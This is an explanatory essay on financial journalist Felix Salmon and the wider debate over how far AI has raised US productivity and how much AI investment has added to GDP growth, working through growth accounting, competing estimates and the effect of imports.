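# Felix Salmon on AI, productivity and US economic growth

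## Felix Salmon's work and the economic terms

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist. He blogged about finance for Reuters, was chief financial correspondent of the US news site Axios from 2018 to 2025, and now writes for Bloomberg News. Since 2014 he has also hosted *Slate Money*, a weekly podcast on business and finance. The later part of his career coincides with a dispute over how artificial intelligence is affecting the US economy. Part of the dispute concerns productivity, or whether people who work with AI will produce more per hour and whether they already do. The rest concerns spending. Companies are buying chips and building data centers on a huge scale, which can add to growth while it lasts, even if the data centers never earn back their cost. The IMF (2026) asked in its magazine whether all this would be a brief bubble or a lasting boom like the one information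 technology brought in the 1990s.

Salmon's signed work is only loosely related to the dispute. Among the recent stories on his Axios author page, the only one about AI is a May 2025 article on investment funds. His colleagues wrote much of what Axios has published on AI and growth, so it is important to distinguish his work from theirs.

### From Reuters to Bloomberg

Salmon wrote his first blog posts in 1999, at a wire service called Bridge News. He went on to work for the economist Nouriel Roubini and the business magazine *Condé Nast Portfolio*. In 2007, a year before the financial crisis, he wrote about collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks cut into slices and sell. He accepted that defaults on risky mortgages could in theory spread to the safest slices and freeze the credit markets, but denied that anyone could predict that they would. He later wrote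 a *Wired* cover story on the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks had used to estimate how likely loans were to default together. His Reuters blog won a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism, in 2012. In 2014 he left Reuters for Fusion, a television channel and website aimed at younger audiences.

Salmon joined Axios in August 2018 and left at the end of May 2025, according to *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon is departing* (Roush, 2025). He then became a senior writer at Bloomberg, starting in September according to his LinkedIn profile. *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer* (Roush, 2025) reported the move on October 22.

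Salmon's longest work from his Axios years is the book *The Phoenix Economy*, published in May 2023. In a notice on his website, also titled *The Phoenix Economy*, he explained the book's idea that the Covid pandemic had opened an era he calls "the New Not Normal", full of surprising shocks both good and bad. The notice does not mention AI. He told PBS's interview program *Firing Line*, in *Felix Salmon* (2023), that most people did not grasp how different this new world was.

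His newsletters are closer to the subject because they give his views on economic forecasting. In the June 9 edition (Axios, 2022), listed on his website as "Don't predict", he called economic forecasts "ubiquitous" and "useless". He argued that economists have a dreadful record of foreseeing recessions and tend to keep forecasting growth even after one has begun. Since recessions are rare, anyone who always predicts growth will usually be right, so a good record is easy to achieve and not very informative. He also listed the top three forecasters of the US economy for each year from 2019 to 2021, according to one industry award, and all nine were different institutions. He also described how Lawrence Summers, as president of Harvard, bet that interest rates would rise and lost the university an estimated $1 billion.

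Nine days later, Salmon (2022) admitted his own mistake in *Axios Markets*. He had been "pretty sure" that inflation had peaked in March at 8.5%, but it reached a new high two months later.

Salmon's 2022 pieces deal with recessions, interest rates and inflation, which are questions about the next year or two. What an hour of work can produce changes more slowly, so the pieces don't show whether he would distrust confident predictions of an AI boom, though he might. His published remarks since the move to Bloomberg don't show this either. In The Confluence Journal's *The Lesson Banks Won’t Teach*, an interview about financial education that does not mention AI, he rejected the idea that market forces generate the best outcomes and complained that roughly one dollar in five of US corporate profit goes to financial firms.

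### Who writes Axios Markets and Axios Macro

Salmon's newsletter started in 2018 as Axios Edge, became Axios Capital, and in June 2022 turned into Axios Markets Weekend, the Saturday edition of a newsletter that Kate Marino, Emily Peck and Matt Phillips put together during the week. Axios' author page, *Felix Salmon*, still describes him as the writer of Axios Markets "on the weekend", but it also lists five newsletter editions from his last eight days in the job, all sent on weekdays. The last dates from Friday, May 30, when Axios (2025) said goodbye to him in Axios Markets.

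Axios Macro is a separate newsletter on the economy and economic policy. Axios launched it the month Salmon moved to Saturdays, and built it around two other journalists, Courtenay Brown and Neil Irwin, whom it had hired from *The New York Times*. The Economic Strategy Group's biographical page, *Neil Irwin*, names Irwin as lead author. In Digiday's *A Q&A with Axios’ Sara Kehaulani Goo on bundling newsletters*, Goo, then the site's editor-in-chief, said Markets would cover what was moving in the markets, while Macro would help readers understand the economy and policy behind the news. The two were still separate in February 2025, when Axios (2025) told readers of Markets to expect more on one story from "our Macro newsletter".

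Salmon could have written for Macro, since Goo also said that the business writers shared material across newsletters and often signed pieces jointly. But no Macro item with his name on it has been found, and working in the same newsroom isn't enough to credit him with one.

The distinction matters in practice because Macro covers the questions on which a reader might want Salmon's opinion. The July 28, 2026 edition (Axios, 2026) covered how much the AI hardware buildout adds to growth and how much of the recent rise in productivity comes from AI. Salmon had left almost fourteen months earlier, so the edition is useful as evidence about the economy but not about his views. Weekday editions of Axios Markets need similar care because several people wrote them, as does *Slate Money*, where each opinion belongs to the host who voiced it.

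### GDP, productivity and capital spending

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians calculate it by adding up household consumption, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports, which were produced in other countries. "Real" GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and economic growth normally means growth in real GDP.

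Capital spending, or capex, is what companies spend on things that last, such as buildings, machines and software. In the AI boom, it mostly means data centers and the computing equipment inside them.

Labor productivity is real output divided by the hours people worked to produce it. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because they and their equipment get more done. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to isolate the second possibility. It is the growth in output that remains after economists have subtracted the growth they attribute to additional labor and additional capital:

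TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

The American economist Robert Solow set out this method in 1957. The remainder includes better technology, but also better management and any errors in measuring the rest.

To see how the terms differ, suppose a tiny country bakes bread and builds ovens. Its people work 2,000 hours a year and produce goods worth $100,000, so GDP is $100,000 and labor productivity is $50 an hour. Its bakeries own ovens and buildings worth $300,000. This year they spend $18,000 on new ovens. That spending is their capex, and if nothing wears out, it increases their capital stock by 6%. Next year people work the same hours, prices don't change, and output rises to $103,000.

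Labor productivity has risen 3%, to $51.50 an hour. Hours did not change, so labor accounts for none of the increase. If capital earns a third of the country's income, the 6% increase in capital accounts for two percentage points. The remaining point is TFP growth, so the bakers became more productive mostly by having more ovens and only a little by baking better.

If the new ovens came from abroad, the $18,000 would still enter GDP as investment, but statisticians would subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase would add nothing to this year's total. The ovens would still bake as much bread next year as locally built ones. A locally built oven that nobody ever uses adds to GDP in the year it is built but never raises productivity. The two halves of the AI dispute therefore need separate answers. The distinction matters a good deal in practice because the US buildout, Axios reports,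 relies heavily on imported chips and servers.

Bakers can also get more bread from the ovens they already own by fitting more in each batch or running them longer. Economists call this higher capital utilization. Unless they adjust for it, the extra output is counted as TFP growth and looks like an improvement in technique.

In 2025 the US economy grew by 2.2% while employment rose by just 0.1%, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Output per worker therefore rose by about 2.1%. This is close to the growth in labor productivity but not identical to it, because the average worker's hours can also change. The cause of the increase can't be determined from these figures, and The Economist thought the evidence that AI was responsible was thin.

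### A higher level or faster growth

People who predict that AI will "raise productivity" may mean a one-time gain, after which productivity growth returns to its old pace, or a permanently faster rate of growth.

US output per hour rose by 2.5% over the year to mid-2026, compared with 1.6% a year over the past two decades, according to figures Axios reported from Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe. The table starts output per hour at 100 and follows three paths. In the first, growth continues at 1.6%. In the second, AI brings a single gain of 5% in the first year and nothing more. In the third, growth stays at 2.5%.

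| After | 1.6% a year | One gain of 5%, then 1.6% a year | 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 101.6 | 106.7 | 102.5 |
| 5 years | 108.3 | 113.7 | 113.1 |
| 10 years | 117.2 | 123.1 | 128.0 |
| 20 years | 137.4 | 144.2 | 163.9 |

For the first five years, a single 5% gain leaves the economy larger than an extra 0.9 points of growth a year would. The faster growth overtakes it in the sixth year, and after twenty years the gap is almost 20 points. The 5% gain is permanent but stays the same size relative to the old path, whereas the extra growth compounds.

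A 5% gain would arrive gradually, because companies adopt new tools at different speeds. If it took five years to spread, productivity would grow by about 2.6% a year during that time and then slow down again. For those five years, the figures would look almost exactly like the start of a permanent acceleration. So even if everyone agreed that AI had caused several years of strong productivity growth, those years would not show whether the faster growth was temporary or permanent.

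### Why the gains can take years to appear

Economists who hope for more than a single gain from AI often call it a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Each round of inventions can bring its own gain, and a long enough series of them amounts to faster growth. But general-purpose technologies have tended to disappoint at first.

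Solow made the best-known remark on the subject in a 1987 book review for *The New York Times*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, but productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another two decades for them to supply half. Even factories that switched often gained little at first. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines off one engine through shafts and belts, and many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came once each machine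 had its own small motor. Builders could then arrange a factory around the flow of work instead of around the shafts, but that usually meant building a new factory.

Similarly, computers required firms to reorganize their offices and supply chains. In *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) list new technology alongside new business models, the entry of innovative firms and the movement of workers and capital to better uses, all of which take time.

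They also cost money before they bring any in, which can distort the statistics. When a company pays its staff to learn new software and redesign their procedures, statisticians count those hours as labor right away but mostly do not count the improved procedures as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern after its shape on a graph.

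The wait for computers to raise productivity did end. US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then roughly twice as fast over the following decade, in the surge that Baily and colleagues date to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Growth then slowed again. Ten years at double the old rate left output per hour roughly 15% above its earlier path, which was a large gain in the level of productivity but not a permanent increase in its growth rate.

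Optimists about AI often cite this history as a reason for patience. Axios wrote in July 2026 that large gains might still come as companies work through the bottlenecks that have held AI back. The argument is reasonable, but a technology that was never going to raise productivity much would produce the same flat figures in its early years. The history of electricity and computers doesn't show how long to wait before concluding that AI is such a technology.

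## Whether AI will raise productivity: the Axios years and the data since

Salmon made his clearest statement about American productivity in his Saturday newsletter for Axios on February 3, 2024, in an item that explained why the US economy was growing faster than its peers without mentioning AI. He credited the country's "boom in productivity" to what his book calls "shaking the Etch-a-Sketch". US unemployment shot up in March and April 2020, unlike in most other rich countries, and many Americans later quit jobs they disliked for better ones. Salmon quoted Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who had told Neil Irwin that the upheaval moved millions of lower-income workers into better jobs, with improved productivity as one result.

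The argument is plausible, since someone who leaves a half-empty restaurant for a busy one can serve more meals an hour without any new technology. But each move produces that gain only once, so a burst of job-switching should raise the level of productivity and then stop adding to its growth. Salmon did not say how long he expected the boom to last.

A few weeks earlier, his colleagues at Axios Macro had asked whether, for AI, 2024 would be more like 1987, when Solow saw no sign of computers in the productivity figures, or 1995, just before productivity growth surged.

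That May, Salmon and his *Slate Money* co-hosts, Emily Peck and Elizabeth Spiers, discussed the economics of AI and robotics on the Big Technology Podcast. The episode description mentions the costs facing OpenAI and Tesla but attributes no opinion to any of the three. No transcript has been found, nor has a signed Bloomberg article in which Salmon says whether AI will raise productivity. The remaining source is one article from his last month at Axios.

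### The investment-fund article

An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. In May 2025 the number of ETFs in the US was approaching the number of stocks. Axios' *How AI could end the ETF boom*, which appears on Salmon's author page, argued that AI might reverse the trend because it would soon be easier for investors to create a strategy than to find a fund that followed it.

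Salmon's example was Generated Assets, a tool from the online brokerage Public that builds a list of stocks from an idea typed into a chat box. A fund of cannabis stocks with the ticker YOLO charged 1.03% a year, and a fund of "sin stocks" called VICE charged 0.99%. The tool would build a similar portfolio for free. He thought the giant index funds were at little risk because their fees were already tiny, but that thousands of more expensive funds were hard to justify.

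An investor with $10,000 in a fund that charges 1% would save about $100 a year by switching to the free tool, and the fund company's recorded fee income would fall by the same $100. At first, investors had to buy the stocks by hand. Public planned to add automatic rebalancing that summer for a fee that its co-chief executive suggested would be well below what the funds charged, so customers who used it would save somewhat less.

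Salmon was skeptical about one of the tool's features, a chart that showed a portfolio meant to copy the S&P 500 growing 3,761% over ten years, when the index itself had grown 248%. The chart gave Nvidia its current weight from the start, when the company was far smaller, and left out the companies that had since dropped out of the index. But he expected AI agents to carry out complicated investment strategies eventually, and concluded that when AI makes laborious work free, financial products designed to save that labor "will start becoming obsolete".

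The ETF boom did not end right away. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that American ETFs now outnumbered American stocks. But a few months is too short a test, because the agents Salmon had in mind were not yet managing people's portfolios.

Salmon's article does not discuss GDP, but his example suggests why free AI services could be hard to measure. Statisticians count fund fees as spending on financial services, so the $100 drops out of recorded output even though the investor owns much the same stocks. Suppose the investor spends it on restaurant meals, and people who used to run the fund find work in the restaurant, so the country now has the meals as well as the portfolio. Real GDP rises if statisticians treat the free tool as the old service at a lower price, but appears unchanged if they record only a smaller fund business and a larger restaurant.

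Either way, the effect would be small. If investors moved $500 billion out of funds charging 1%, they would save $5 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of a $30 trillion economy. A technology has to make a lot of work cheaper before it noticeably raises national productivity, and economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will affect.

### The Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu estimates

*What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation*, a July 2023 Axios article, gave a simple version of the optimistic calculation. There is no good evidence that Salmon wrote the article. If AI makes people 30% more productive at work involving words, numbers and ideas, and such work is 60% of all labor, overall productivity rises by 18%. Over ten years, that would add 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the 1.5% the Congressional Budget Office was forecasting.

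The article also cited a study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' hourly output by 14%. Brynjolfsson told Axios that AI was closer to where computers were in 1995 than in 1987, because companies would need less additional investment to use AI than they had needed for computers.

Goldman Sachs had published a similar forecast that March. Its economists went through the tasks in American jobs and estimated that AI could eventually do about a quarter of the work. They assumed that it would replace about 7% of workers, most of whom would find other jobs, and make a much larger group more productive. From this they forecast just under 1.5 percentage points of extra US labor productivity growth a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. The bank also forecast a 7% increase in annual global GDP, or almost $7 trillion, as The Economist reported in *Your job is (probably)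 safe from artificial intelligence* (2023). The ten years would begin only once companies had widely adopted AI, so slow growth in 2024 or 2025 could not refute the forecast.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, reached a far lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method relies on a standard result that when an activity becomes cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. He estimated the share and the saving in four steps.

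1. About 20% of the work Americans do, weighted by pay, consists of tasks that AI could perform or speed up considerably.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. AI would reduce the labor cost of those tasks by 27%, the average of 14% in the customer-support study and 40% in an experiment on professional writing.
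4. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 15%.

Multiplying these together gives the total:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

This is the gain over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu considered it an upper limit because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, while much of the remaining work is harder.

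Goldman's 16% is a gain in labor productivity and includes the effect of any equipment companies buy in response to AI, while Acemoglu's 0.7% is a gain in total factor productivity and does not. But this difference explains little of the gap. When Acemoglu added the extra investment he expected, his estimate of the GDP gain was still about 1% to 1.5% over ten years, less than a tenth of Goldman's figure.

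The two estimates differ mainly in the share of work that benefits from AI. Axios applied a saving of 30% on each task to 60% of all labor, whereas Acemoglu applied a similar saving, 27%, to less than 5%.

Critics of each estimate have also focused on this point. Goldman started with what AI could do and assumed that companies would eventually use it that way. A company may decide not to if it has to reorganize a department or check every answer, or if the task takes only ten minutes a week. The second step in Acemoglu's calculation allows for this.

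But his 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where companies often have to pay for a system built around one task. A general-purpose chatbot costs much less to set up. He also left out new products and scientific discoveries, and assumed AI's abilities would stay roughly where they were in 2023. The Richmond Fed quotes his conclusion that, given the tasks current models are meant to perform, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

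Those models are now old. In the writing experiment behind the 40% figure, people needed about half an hour to do each task unaided. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measured much longer tasks, most of them in software, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). On its newer tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeeded half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. Acemoglu's formula still works, but the original 0.7% is no longer a convincing upper limit, because newer inputs could produce a very different answer. If AI could help with half of all tasks, companies found it worthwhile for half of those, and it halved labor costs on the tasks where they used it, the TFP gain would be almost 7%. Nobody has established that those are the right numbers, and success on longer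 software tasks doesn't show how many employers will reorganize their offices.

Financial markets give another indication of what to expect. Michael Feroli, JPMorgan's chief US economist, explained in the July 2023 Axios article that people who expect their incomes to grow at 4% a year instead of 2% will want to spend more now. The economy can't yet produce more, so real interest rates have to rise to hold spending back. That year The Economist thought investors expected fairly modest effects from AI. By early 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, believed investors were starting to side with the "techno-optimists" against the Federal Reserve and most economists, according to Fortune (2026). This shift is evidence about investors' expectations rather than productivity itself.

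### Weak links

AI can become much better at many tasks without making the economy grow much faster. Charles Jones of Stanford expects modest effects for at least a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published his argument. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, despite the arrival of electricity and computers. Each new technology may have made up for the fading effects of the last, and AI could do the same.

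Jones expects a slow start mainly because of what he calls weak links. Making something usually requires many tasks, and the slowest ones limit total output. An architect whose AI draws up plans in a minute still has to wait for the planning office and the builders.

In their preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied how automation had contributed to past growth in important parts of the US economy. They found that most TFP growth came from better machines. On a given task, capital's productivity had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than labor's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. When they projected the process forward, growth accelerated, but slowly, because people continued to do some essential tasks.

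The table shows how this works, using Axios' assumption that AI helps with 60% of labor. The second column multiplies the improvement by 60%. The third assumes that every task is essential and that people must do the other 40% at their old speed.

| Productivity in the 60% of work that AI helps with | Overall gain by multiplication | Overall gain if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% | 18% | 16% |
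| Doubles | 60% | 43% |
| Rises tenfold | 540% | 117% |
| Becomes unlimited | Unlimited | 150% |

Weak links make almost no difference for a 30% improvement, so they are a poor argument against Goldman's forecast. They are a stronger argument against predictions that AI will soon cause explosive growth. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a more than 10% chance that global growth would exceed 30% a year at some point this century. In the table, even infinitely fast AI only multiplies output by two and a half. Being very good at software is not enough to go further, because AI would also have to take over the remaining 40% of work, much of which is physical. AI progress could eventually make that possible, especially if it leads to capable robots.

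### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

The economist Alex Imas had expected AI's effects to show up in national statistics soon. In the March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that the effects seemed to be appearing, after a large upward revision to the data. He too thought tasks AI did not speed up were limiting the overall gain.

Brynjolfsson was more confident. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his argument that companies had reached the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when their earlier spending on training and reorganization starts to raise productivity. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average annual rate of the previous decade. The Economist's later figures for output and employment imply smaller but still good growth of about 2.1%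 per worker.

Neither figure shows that AI was responsible. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, but says the data are too limited to credit AI with the difference. Starting in 2022 inflates the second number, because productivity fell that year and part of the growth that followed was a recovery. The improvement also began before most companies had done much with generative AI.

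By March 2026, Goldman's own economists had found no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy, according to Fortune, though they did find gains of around 30% in customer support and software development. Axios had assumed the same saving in 2023, but across much more of the economy. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reported that executives described larger gains from AI than the data showed. Executives may exaggerate, but researchers at the San Francisco Fed also thought that a productivity boom might become clear only in retrospect.

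Ernie Tedeschi has a different explanation for the recent growth. In July, Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026) reported his finding that American companies were getting more out of each hour of labor mostly by using their existing capital more heavily. If so, the boom might not last, because companies can't run equipment such as a bakery's ovens for more than 24 hours a day.

The finding is consistent with AI playing a role, because the capital in heavier use includes clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. If more people use chatbots and a half-idle cluster fills up, its owner's output rises with hardly any additional labor. Growth accounting attributes this to capital utilization, even though demand for AI caused it. Tedeschi calls AI "part of the story". His analysis is better evidence against the claim that AI has already made workers in general much more productive,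 which Brynjolfsson's harvest would require.

The productivity boom began too early for AI to have been its original cause, which gives some support to Salmon's 2024 argument but does not show that job-switching was the cause. His explanation also works less well for the most recent growth. By 2025 Americans were quitting their jobs less often than before the pandemic, so the great reshuffle was over, yet output per hour rose 2.5% in the year to mid-2026. Tedeschi also found that machines were running harder, whereas workers in more suitable jobs would produce more even with machines running at their usual pace.

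## How much AI investment adds to US growth: the debate since mid-2025

In 2025 AI was easy to see in US investment figures, but economists could find little clear sign of it in the productivity figures. They disagreed about how much of the country's growth came from AI investment, with estimates ranging from nearly all of it in the first half of the year to about a fifth for the year as a whole.

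### Salmon on AI spending and a possible bubble

Salmon has often discussed AI companies and their financing on *Slate Money*, but it is hard to tell what he thinks of the AI boom. A limited search found no article about AI spending under his byline at Axios or Bloomberg, and no statement from him about how much of GDP growth that spending accounts for.

The question was still minor while Salmon was at Axios. In March 2025, two months before he left, Goldman Sachs explained why AI spending was not raising measured GDP, according to Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025). US statisticians usually treat a chip as a component of some other product, and rented cloud computing as a running cost, so neither counts as investment. The bank expected most of this spending to stay out of the investment figures unless the government changed its methods. It forecast only a "moderate boost" to GDP that year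 from data centers, servers and networking equipment.

On the podcast, Salmon and his co-hosts, Peck and Spiers, discussed the idea of an AI bubble in September 2025. Nvidia had announced it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI to help build data centers full of Nvidia's chips. A supplier that finances its customers can make demand look stronger than it is, and Slate's *Three-Headed AI Unicorn* lists the deal as one that might strengthen the argument that AI is a bubble. Around New Year, the hosts discussed AI's role in the 2025 stock market, in which American shares did well but foreign shares did better.

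In early April 2026, Slate reports, the three tried to make sense of OpenAI's valuation after the company raised $122 billion. Two weeks later they discussed Allbirds, a sneaker company that had announced a move into AI infrastructure, and explained why the plan sounded absurd but was clever financial engineering. In May they discussed how demand for AI computing had helped raise Alphabet's first-quarter revenue to $110 billion, and why that might not be a sign of future growth.

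The Allbirds episode comes closest to an opinion, but it concerns one company's finances, and Slate's summary credits it to all three hosts. Salmon also did not take part in the April 2026 episode in which Peck alone interviewed Acemoglu about AI and jobs.

### The claim that AI was carrying the economy

The claim became prominent in the summer of 2025, just after Salmon left Axios. On July 19 the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted a passage by the investor Paul Kedrosky that included one analyst's guess that AI capital spending might amount to about 2% of US GDP that year, after a standard multiplier for the further spending it would set off. In early August Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta expected to make $364 billion of capital investments in 2025. That equals about 1.2% of US GDP, although some of the money would be spent abroad.

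Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column went further the same month, concluding that nobody disputed that AI investment was behind the vast majority of American growth. Its main figures came from Neil Irwin. In the first half of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 25%, while GDP grew at 1.2%.

To compare the two numbers, one has to know how big the category is. It makes up about 4% of GDP, so its contribution to growth was roughly:

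0.04 × 25% = 1 percentage point

That is most of the 1.2%. Consumer spending is more than two-thirds of GDP, but if it grows by 1%, it adds only 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. So Neil Dutta, an economist at the research firm Renaissance Macro, could find that AI investment had contributed more to growth that year than consumer spending had.

Dutta was comparing increases in spending, and the increase from a few companies was larger than the increase from America's 340 million consumers. The Axios column misstated this as the companies spending more in total than consumers, who spend around $20 trillion a year, about fifty times what the companies were investing.

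The most widely quoted number came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In September, using revised data, he calculated that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The calculation appeared in many newsletters and articles, including Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*.

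Furman's 92% is correct as arithmetic, but the category it covers doesn't measure AI. Statisticians used that category long before the boom, and it includes telephone equipment, medical scanners and payroll software as well as servers. It leaves out data-center buildings. Reports that repeated the number often dropped these distinctions. For example, *How a bad bet built the internet*, from the Seattle public radio station KUOW, described the 92% as the share due to "data centers and artificial intelligence". Furman (2025) was more careful in *Is the A.I. Boom Just Vibes?*, where he told his interviewer that something enormous was going on but that it was hard to put a number on it.

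AI's share of growth can also be large because the rest of the economy is weak. If AI contributes one percentage point, that is 83% of the total when GDP grows by 1.2%, but only a third when GDP grows by 3%. If the rest of the economy shrank, AI's share would be more than 100%.

### Subtracting imports

The bigger problem with the 92% figure is that much of the equipment was imported. Like the bakers' imported ovens, a server made in Taiwan adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, because statisticians subtract its price as an import. Anyone who looks only at the investment line credits the purchase to AI but subtracts the import from the rest of the economy's contribution.

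Suppose a country's GDP rises by $2 in a year. Investment in AI rises by $1.20, and $0.80 of that goes on additional imported equipment.

| | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| AI investment | +$1.20 |
| Imported AI equipment | −$0.80 |
| Everything else | +$1.60 |
| GDP | +$2.00 |

Of $2 in growth, AI investment accounts for $0.40, or 20%, because only that much of the $1.20 invested paid for things the country made itself. Counting the full $1.20 would raise AI investment's share to 60% and cut the rest of the economy's share from 80% to 40%.

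Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the US accounts for the first three quarters of 2025. Spending on IT and AI gave demand an outsized boost, but its contribution to GDP growth was smaller once they allowed for imports. They also stress that American data centers serve customers around the world. When a company in France pays for an American AI service, the payment counts as a US export, so some of the money that left the country to buy chips may come back later. That would raise GDP while the data centers are running, not while companies are building them.

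According to the investment firm PIMCO, US imports of servers and chips have increased by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-center buildings has increased by about $16 billion. Companies have also spent more on software and research, much of which they do in the United States, so the imports don't offset all of AI investment's contribution to GDP. PIMCO estimates that AI added roughly half a percentage point to growth in 2025 and could have added about a full point if the hardware hadn't been imported.

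Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar figure of about 0.4 points by counting only the spending he could plausibly link to AI. He thinks headlines about huge investments have misled people, because companies usually announce plans that cover several years. A $600 billion plan spread over four years amounts to $150 billion a year, and only the increase over what the company was already spending adds to growth. Some of the money also replaces other IT purchases the company would otherwise have made.

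The economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, so by these two estimates AI accounted for about a fifth of that growth. Part of the difference from Furman's 92% is that his figure covers the first half of the year, when growth was slower. Most of the rest is due to imports and the broad category he used. The lower estimates are a much better guide to how much AI investment added to American output.

Bivens also considers AI's contribution small compared with that of technology investment in the late 1990s. Kedrosky found that spending on AI data centers had already passed the peak of telecom spending during the dot-com boom, but they could both be right. Kedrosky was looking at one industry's spending on infrastructure, whereas in the 1990s companies of every kind were also buying computers and software for their offices.

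### What would have happened without the boom

None of these estimates shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in August 2025 that "GDP is only growing because of AI capex". That is a claim about cause, whereas a contribution to growth is an arithmetic calculation that statisticians make after the fact. If companies had not built the data centers, some of the people and money that went into them would have gone to other uses.

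Right after giving the 92% figure, Slow Boring pointed out that much of the money and many of the resources would have gone to some other sector. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, reported Dutta's similar concern that the rush to build data centers could make it harder to build houses. An electrician who spends the year wiring a data center can't wire apartments. Data centers also use a lot of electricity, which can raise prices for everyone else, and companies that borrow heavily compete with other borrowers for funds. Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom. His very rough guess was that growth in other sectors could have made up about half of AI's contribution.

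The main reply is that other companies had little interest in investing, so nothing else was about to take the place of AI spending. PIMCO describes US investment outside AI in 2025 as "stagnant to contractionary". If businesses were putting off new factories because they didn't know what tariffs they would face, slightly cheaper loans might not have changed their minds. Krugman argued along these lines in *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?*, saying that the surge in AI spending had offset the damage from President Trump's tariffs in the short run.

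Weak investment elsewhere could also be a result of AI crowding it out, so the weakness alone doesn't show whether other investment would have been weak without AI. The timing offers a little more evidence. Tariffs rose abruptly in the spring of 2025 and would have discouraged investment with or without data centers. But the Federal Reserve, which kept interest rates unchanged in the first half of that year, might have cut them sooner if the economy had looked weaker. Lower rates take time to work, so without the AI spending, other sectors would probably have replaced little of it within six months and more within two years.

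Imported hardware, such as servers made in Taiwan, takes few American workers away from other projects, although companies still have to raise the money to pay for it. Competition for workers is mostly confined to the domestic part of the boom, which is the part that adds to GDP. If PIMCO's estimate of half a point is right and other sectors would have replaced half of it, AI investment raised growth in 2025 by about a quarter of a point. That is a useful contribution for one small part of the economy, but far less than the claim that nothing else was growing implies.

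### Share prices and borrowing

AI may also have raised growth through the stock market. People whose shares go up tend to spend a little more, and this counts as consumer spending, so estimates of AI investment exclude it. Bivens calculates that a $10 trillion fall in wealth would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or two cents per dollar lost. According to the August 2025 Axios column, Microsoft and Nvidia together were worth about $2.5 trillion more than a year earlier. If the same two cents applies to gains, that increase would have raised spending by about $50 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP. The two companies' true effect was probably smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares, but many other companies' shares also rose with AI.

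The same calculation shows why a crash would matter. The $200 billion in Bivens's example is 0.65% of GDP, more than the 0.4 points of growth he attributes to AI investment. Companies would probably cut back on data centers at the same time.

Investment stops contributing to growth if it merely stays level. If companies spend $400 billion on data centers one year and, with prices unchanged, $400 billion the next, the contribution in the second year is zero. If they then cut spending to $300 billion, the lost $100 billion is about 0.3% of GDP. But if half of the canceled spending would have gone on foreign equipment, GDP would lose only half as much. Imports therefore reduce both the boom's contribution to growth and the direct effect of a bust.

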